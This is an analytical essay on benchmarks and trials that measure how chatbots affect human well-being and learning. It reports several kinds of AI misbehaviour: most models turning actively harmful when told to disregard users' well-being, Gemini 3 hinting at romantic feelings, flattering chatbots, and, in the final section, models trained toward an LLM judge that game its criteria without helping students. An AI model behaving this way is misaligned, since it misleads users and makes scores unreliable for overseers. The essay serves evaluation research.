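Fifteen models responded to 800 scenarios under three conditions: with their default behaviour, with instructions to prioritise the principles, and with instructions to disregard them. One scenario, according to the news site ForkLog, involves a college student who plans to stay up all night before an exam.

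By default, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria. In an earlier count of 14 models, every one improved when told to follow the principles, by 17% on average, according to HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?*. But when the researchers told the models to disregard human well-being, most became actively harmful (more than two-thirds according to Rumage, two-thirds according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*). Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up. When asked whether it had feelings, Gemini 3 replied that with this user "it's different" and asked whether the user felt a spark too. All of these models date from 2025, so the results don't show which current models would hold up.

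Rumage reports that the bad instructions were meant to imitate how a user's language might steer a model, for example if she seemed lonely and dependent. An explicit order to ignore her well-being imitates this poorly. It better tests whether a company could turn a model against its own customers, which matters a great deal for companion apps. ImpactBench's persistent simulated users more closely resemble the student at her deadline.

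Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned HumaneBench into 25 metrics and applied their own method. Ten newer models passed 64.4% of the positive tests and 34.0% of the negative ones. That looks much worse than "acceptable by default", though the principles are the same. The scenarios, judge and scoring all differ, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to pressure. A list of principles therefore doesn't determine a score, even roughly. Andalib Samandari, who helped develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that the benchmark represents "our view on what being humane means" and that people in other cultures might want something else.

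### Weights

A buyer or a regulator usually wants to know which model is better overall, and the answer depends on how much each score counts. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Grok 4.6 on positive metrics (71.5 against 70.5), and Grok did clearly better on negative ones (64.3 against 59.8). If positive metrics carry a share $w$ of the total weight, Opus ranks higher only if:

$$71.5w + 59.8(1-w) > 70.5w + 64.3(1-w)$$

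This works out at $w > 4.5/5.5$, or about 82%. Someone would prefer Opus only if they cared more than four and a half times as much about desirable behaviour as about avoiding harm.

That result depends on how much each benchmark counts. ImpactBench's overall rates count every conversation equally, so a benchmark with more metrics has more influence. Two sources, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. MIT Media Lab's open call for metrics, *Open Benchmark for the Human Impact of AI (AI Impact Bench)*, says that experts are unlikely to agree fully on which behaviours matter and that a set of benchmarks should make room for them all. When every conversation counts equally, however, whoever writes the most metrics gets the most weight.

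Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores, giving each benchmark equal weight. Opus then gets 69.6 and 55.9, and Grok gets 66.9 and 58.6. The tipping point falls from 82% to 50%, so the two models tie if positive and negative metrics are weighted equally. GPT-5.6 Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm. The team also found that Terra's 0.2-point lead over Luna on positive metrics was too small to be meaningful, and that it reversed if they left out either the Stanford list or KORA.

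MIT Media Lab says ImpactBench does not impose a single weighting or name a best model, but its "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary for the public, gives each model an overall grade. Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. Both scores match the result of pooling all conversations, which would give positive metrics 57% of the weight simply because there are more of them. Readers can apply a different weighting to the separate scores, but most parents comparing two labels will probably look only at the grade.

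Equal counting also ignores how serious a failure is. Using a pet name for the user and mishandling a suicidal message each count as one failed conversation. By Scanlon's argument about urgency, the weights should depend on how serious the harm is, not on how many metrics someone wrote.

### Means and thresholds

Suppose an evaluator scores an assistant on seven needs. It gets 80 on six of them and 20 on learning. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by seven, which gives 71.4. The geometric mean, which the Flourishing AI Benchmark uses, multiplies the scores and takes the seventh root:

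$$\sqrt[7]{80^6 \times 20} \approx 65.6$$

If the evaluator had left learning off the list, both means would be 80. Choosing the stricter mean lowers the assistant's score by about 6 points, while dropping learning raises it by 9 or 14, depending on the mean. So a developer who wanted a flattering score would gain more by arguing about which needs to include than about which mean to use.

With either mean, a high score on one need can make up for a low score on another. A threshold instead requires the assistant to reach a minimum score on every need. The table compares the three methods, using an illustrative minimum of 50.

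| Scores on seven needs | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum of 50 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 80, one at 20 | 71.4 | 65.6 | Fails |
| Six at 90, one at 20 | 80.0 | 72.6 | Fails |
| All seven at 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 | Passes |

If an assistant improves from 80 to 90 on everything except learning, the gain fully offsets its failure on learning under the arithmetic mean and offsets about half of it under the geometric mean, but the assistant still fails the threshold. The only assistant that passes is the mediocre one, which scores 60 on everything and has the lowest means in the table.

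Thresholds, as in London and Heidari's model, fit the idea of a need better than a mean does, because good privacy protection doesn't make up for failing to teach the student to argue. Trade-offs are more reasonable for interests above the level of need, so an evaluator could use a mean to rank the assistants that pass every threshold.

The drawback is that small differences near the minimum can decide whether a model passes. If a regulator required a pass rate of 50% on positive and negative metrics in each of ImpactBench's three domains, five of the ten models would pass. If she raised the minimum to 55%, Claude Sonnet 5 would fail because it avoided psychological harm in 54.7% of tests, a shortfall of 0.3 points that a rerun could easily reverse. To guard against this, she could fail a model only when its whole confidence interval lies below the minimum, and treat models whose interval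 crosses it as undecided.

Requiring a score of at least 50% for avoiding cognitive offloading would fail all ten models, since none scored above 29%. If they all do students' thinking for them, they should all fail, though that doesn't help a university choose between them. But theories of need set thresholds for people's lives, such as a minimum level of competence, and a model's score in simulated conversations doesn't measure a student's competence. An assistant that fails half of these tests might do little harm to a student with a good tutor and a lot to one with nobody else to ask.

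For the gravest harms, such as encouraging suicide, an evaluator might allow no failures at all. ImpactBench has only six conversations per metric for each model, and a model that failed one time in ten would pass all six more than half the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from such a model, the evaluator would need 29 conversations on that metric.

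## Checking the scores against what happens to people

ImpactBench's ten models passed 45.9% of the tests for behaviour that supports learning. That figure describes what they did in conversations with another language model, which had no essay to hand in and nothing to learn. Before a university concludes that its students would be better off with a higher-scoring assistant, it has to assume a chain of four things:

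1. Test behaviour: in simulated conversations, the assistant asks what the student has written before offering any text of its own.
2. Behaviour in use: it does the same with real students, who write differently and come back the next day.
3. Effect on the person: students who use it get better at building an argument.
4. Lasting effect: they can still do it in an exam months later, without the assistant.

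Any step between an assistant's score and its effect on people can fail. For example, the assistant might question real students exactly as it questioned the simulated ones, but the real students might switch to a different assistant. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators will ultimately have to relate the behaviours they score to validated human outcomes.

### Construct validity

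Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists needed it because nobody can observe a trait like depression directly and compare it with a questionnaire score. They rely on several kinds of evidence instead, which an evaluator could apply to a learning score:

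- Content: the test covers the important parts of learning. Six turns of conversation can't include practice over a term.
- Convergence: models that do well also do well on other tests of the same thing. ImpactBench borrowed metrics from HumanAgencyBench, so agreement between those two would prove little.
- Discrimination: the score doesn't simply track something else, such as how often the model refuses requests.
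- Ecological validity: the test conversations resemble ordinary ones.
- Prediction: people who use higher-scoring assistants learn more. Researchers check medical licensing exams in a similar way, by comparing candidates' marks with their later performance as doctors.

Consistent scoring can't replace this evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while missing much of what it is meant to cover. Likewise, the 83% agreement between ImpactBench's judge and its experts is about whether a behaviour occurred, not whether it helps anyone.

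For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real lead from noise. The review also found that 21.7% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, the figure that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of something whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Only about half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting.

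The review ends in 2024 and mostly covers skills such as reasoning and coding, so it doesn't describe the newer benchmarks of well-being. ImpactBench does better in some respects, because it defines its metrics and reports confidence intervals. But none of the benchmarks of needs or flourishing discussed so far appears to have any published predictive evidence, the kind that matters most for claims about people's lives.

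### Whether test behaviour carries over into use

ImpactBench and most other evaluations test models through developer interfaces, but most people use apps, which add their own instructions and safeguards. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a study of this difference. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 model variants, using anonymised data about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with the developer interfaces. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer.

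This suggests that benchmarks run through the developer interface aren't missing much protection. But the comparison was about crises, and the result may not hold for homework, where an app's study mode could make a big difference. Many of the 157 simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so, as with ImpactBench, the failure rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

### Trials that measure people

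Several teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots and measured how the people fared. None of the teams chose the chatbots by benchmark score, but their results still bear on whether behaviour that looks good in a transcript helps people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The nine conditions combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants' loneliness and socialising both fell by tiny amounts, with coefficients of −0.02 on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5 respectively. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes.

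People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, and people who were having a bad month may have used it more.

In an exploratory analysis, language models classified the chatbot's messages. About 47% of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text version also most often reminded people of the value of human connection. A benchmark that counted empathetic messages would have ranked it first, yet for the same amount of daily use, people in the text group ended up lonelier and more dependent than those in either voice group.

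This doesn't show that empathy is harmful. Text and voice differ in many other ways, and the differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04. The voice groups also spent more time chatting, and because the assignment itself affected that time, controlling for it can create or hide a difference. But the result is a good reason not to assume that more supportive messages leave people better supported.

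Advice that scores well on safety can also fail to help. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. An automated grader, followed by a manual review, found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers blocked those before anyone saw them. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group. These conversations would rightly have scored very well on a safety benchmark, and a reader might easily have taken that score to mean that the advice was good for people. However, the conversations were short, and 59.5% of the hobby group also reported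 following advice, so the question about following it may have been too loose.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied one kind of behaviour much more precisely. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warmer versions 7 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, and felt 6 points sadder when conversations with them ended. Any difference in emotional health was within 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no discernible difference in social health, which included loneliness.

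A null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, reports little or no effect on diet or mood, but its groups had only 26 to 28 people. The narrow interval in Kirk and colleagues' trial is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, at least between one version of the chatbot and another.

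None of these trials measured need satisfaction as a main outcome. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) comes closer, because couples rated how well a chatbot supported their autonomy, competence and relatedness. Ratings for competence and relatedness differed between versions of the chatbot, but ratings for autonomy didn't. More than half the participants gave autonomy a 6 or 7 out of 7, which left little room for one version to score higher. They were also rating the chatbot, and people can find a chatbot supportive without having their needs better met in the rest of their lives.

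Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research suggesting that unguided reliance on AI can reduce what people learn, while systems that prompt them to reason can strengthen their judgement. This research supports the direction in which ImpactBench scores these behaviours, but it doesn't establish that people would learn more from a model that scores ten points higher.

### Feeling more connected while seeing fewer people

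Suppose that over two months of using a chatbot, the lonely man's rating of how connected he feels rises from 3 to 5 out of 7, but he goes from seeing friends three times a week to once. On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial also became less lonely and socialised less, although the people who felt less lonely may not have been the same ones who socialised less. Whether the man is better off depends on which theory of need is used.

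| Theory | Likely conclusion | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow's hierarchy | His need for love is only partly met, because it includes a place in a group | He still belongs to a group that matters to him |
| Self-determination theory | His need for relatedness is better met, because the need concerns what he experiences | His well-being doesn't improve, or he feels unable to stop |
| VanderWeele's flourishing measure | His relationships score higher, because he rates them himself | His scores for health or meaning fall |
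| Max-Neef | The chatbot is probably a pseudo-satisfier of affection | The relief lasts, and he has people to ring in a crisis |
| Doyal and Gough | It is too early to say, because relationships matter for their effects on health and autonomy | His health and ability to act on his choices a year later |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | He has lost nothing if he could still see his friends and prefers not to | His friends have stopped inviting him, or he is afraid to go |

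Self-determination theory looks the most favourable to the chatbot, but it also supplies a good test. Deci and Ryan identify needs by their effects, much as we know a plant needs water because it wilts without it. If the chatbot satisfied his need for relatedness, he should be doing better in other ways too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions raised people's sense of being understood by 10 points but produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used a flattering or a neutral chatbot for three weeks. Those with the flattering one felt more understood by it but less satisfied with their real social contacts, although they spent as much time with others. Both results suggest that feeling understood by a chatbot is often not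 enough to meet the need for relatedness, though benefits might take longer than a month to appear.

His other needs matter too. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) concludes that chatbots can both support and constrain all three needs in self-determination theory. For instance, people can feel that they are directing their own exploration while the AI sets its limits. So even a self-determination theorist would need to look beyond a high rating for relatedness.

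Seeing fewer people isn't always a loss. If the man's friends used to mock him, two more evenings at home might be an improvement. An evaluator should therefore record contact and connection separately and find out why contact fell. If his health worsens and he has nobody to ring, the change would be harmful under nearly all of these theories. But if he stays healthy, content and free to see people but rarely does, the verdict will probably still depend on the theory. More data won't change that, so the evaluator has to say in advance which theory the score relies on.

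### A worked validation study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a high score on a benchmark of needs predicts that people's needs will be better met. It decides that the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference that size, the average person in the better group would be ahead of about 58% of the other group. It is a realistic target, since Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 on satisfaction with social contact. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

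$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.2^2} = 392$$

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. About 11% of participants dropped out of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. To end up with 392 in each group at that rate, the team should recruit 441 for each, or 882 in all. It could then proceed as follows:

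1. Make two versions of one model, with instructions that produce a high score and a low score on the benchmark. If the team compared two companies' models instead, one might win because it was faster or knew more.
2. Before recruiting anyone, publish the prediction that need satisfaction will be higher in the high-scoring group after eight weeks.
3. Assign people to a version at random without telling them which. Exclude anyone in crisis, and block dangerous replies in both versions.
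4. Measure the satisfaction and frustration of autonomy, competence and relatedness at the start, every two weeks during the trial, and three months after it ends. Ask about people's lives as a whole, not about the assistant.
5. Add outcomes that don't depend on how people feel, such as an argument written without help, and have people keep a diary of time spent with others.
6. Score a sample of the real conversations with the benchmark's own criteria.
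7. Compare everyone in the groups to which chance assigned them, however much they used the assistant. A good assistant might lead people to use it less, and an analysis of heavy users alone would miss that.

The starting measurement also makes the study more sensitive. If people's scores at the start and at eight weeks correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the starting scores reduces the number of people needed in each group from 392 to about 251. Without that adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,568 people in each group, four times the 392.

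Comparing two versions can't show whether either is better than no chatbot, so a team with the resources should add a third group without one. This group can also help show whether an assistant protects against a decline, an effect that *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for students, set out to separate from boosting well-being. If need satisfaction stays level during exams among students with the assistant and falls among those without it, the assistant may have helped, even though a before-and-after comparison of the students with it would show no change. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found the opposite problem. Several changes that someone might have credited to personalised chatbots came mainly from repeated use, and also appeared with a chatbot that wasn't personalised.

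Any of these results would count against the benchmark:

- The real conversations score about the same in both groups. The benchmark then doesn't predict behaviour in use, perhaps because real users push less hard than simulated ones.
- The conversations differ but the people don't. With 392 in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.02 would therefore rule out a benefit of 0.2, while an estimate of 0.10 would leave the question open.
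- People in the low-scoring group have their needs better met. This would be the worst result, because buyers who relied on the score would be choosing the worse assistant.
- The high-scoring group is ahead at eight weeks but not three months later. The score might still predict short-term relief.
- The high-scoring group feels more competent but writes worse arguments without help. The learning criteria would then be rewarding a feeling.

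A good result would support the benchmark only for people like the participants and for differences like the one tested. Because the team blocked dangerous replies, it would learn nothing about the criteria for the most serious harms, so those criteria will have to rest on clinical evidence. The team also wouldn't know which criteria had made the difference. To find out, it could run a second trial in which the two versions differed in only one behaviour, such as asking for the student's ideas first.

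### When developers train towards the score

Even a validated score can stop being valid once developers use it as a target. A developer can generate scenarios like the benchmark's, have an LLM judge score the replies, and adjust the model to raise the score. The model learns to do whatever the judge scores highly, such as asking one guiding question before writing a student's essay anyway. Guiding questions may have been a good sign before training, if assistants that asked them usually also left the writing to the student. After training, the model scores higher even though the student learns no more than before.

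This can happen without any intention to cheat. Bean and colleagues note that when many developers work to improve their scores on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it. Human ratings have a similar weakness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month. The same team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term ratings may be one reason, but the trend alone isn't enough to establish that.

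Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items secret, which for ImpactBench would mean unpublished scenarios. These would show whether a model had memorised the public scenarios, but not whether it had learned to satisfy the wording of the criteria. To detect that, the evaluator needs whole metrics that developers have never seen, preferably by different authors. If a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 80% on the public metrics but only from 50% to 55% on the secret ones, most of the improvement is probably specific to the public test.

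Keeping metrics secret prevents outsiders from criticising them, which is why ImpactBench publishes its metrics and transcripts. Hidden metrics also become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who sees the hidden score for ten versions and releases the best one has started to select for it. The evaluator can limit how often each developer gets a score and replace some of the metrics each time. A second judge from another company would also help, since a model that has learned to get high scores from one judge may also get them from that judge on the secret metrics.

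Held-out criteria still measure only behaviour, so the evaluator should also repeat the trial with people after developers have trained on the benchmark. If scores have risen but people's needs are no better met, the training has improved only the scores. Developers shouldn't train on the trial's questionnaires, since that would invite social reward hacking. The quality of an argument that a student writes without help is harder to inflate than questionnaire answers.

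Trials are slow, and companies replace models quickly. Fang and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, but by 2026 OpenAI no longer offered it in its app, so Transluce could reach it only through the developer interface. It therefore makes more sense to run trials on behaviours than on products. If a trial shows that students learn more when an assistant asks for their ideas first, that will probably still be true after the tested model is gone, and a benchmark can check whether its successor asks for students' ideas first.
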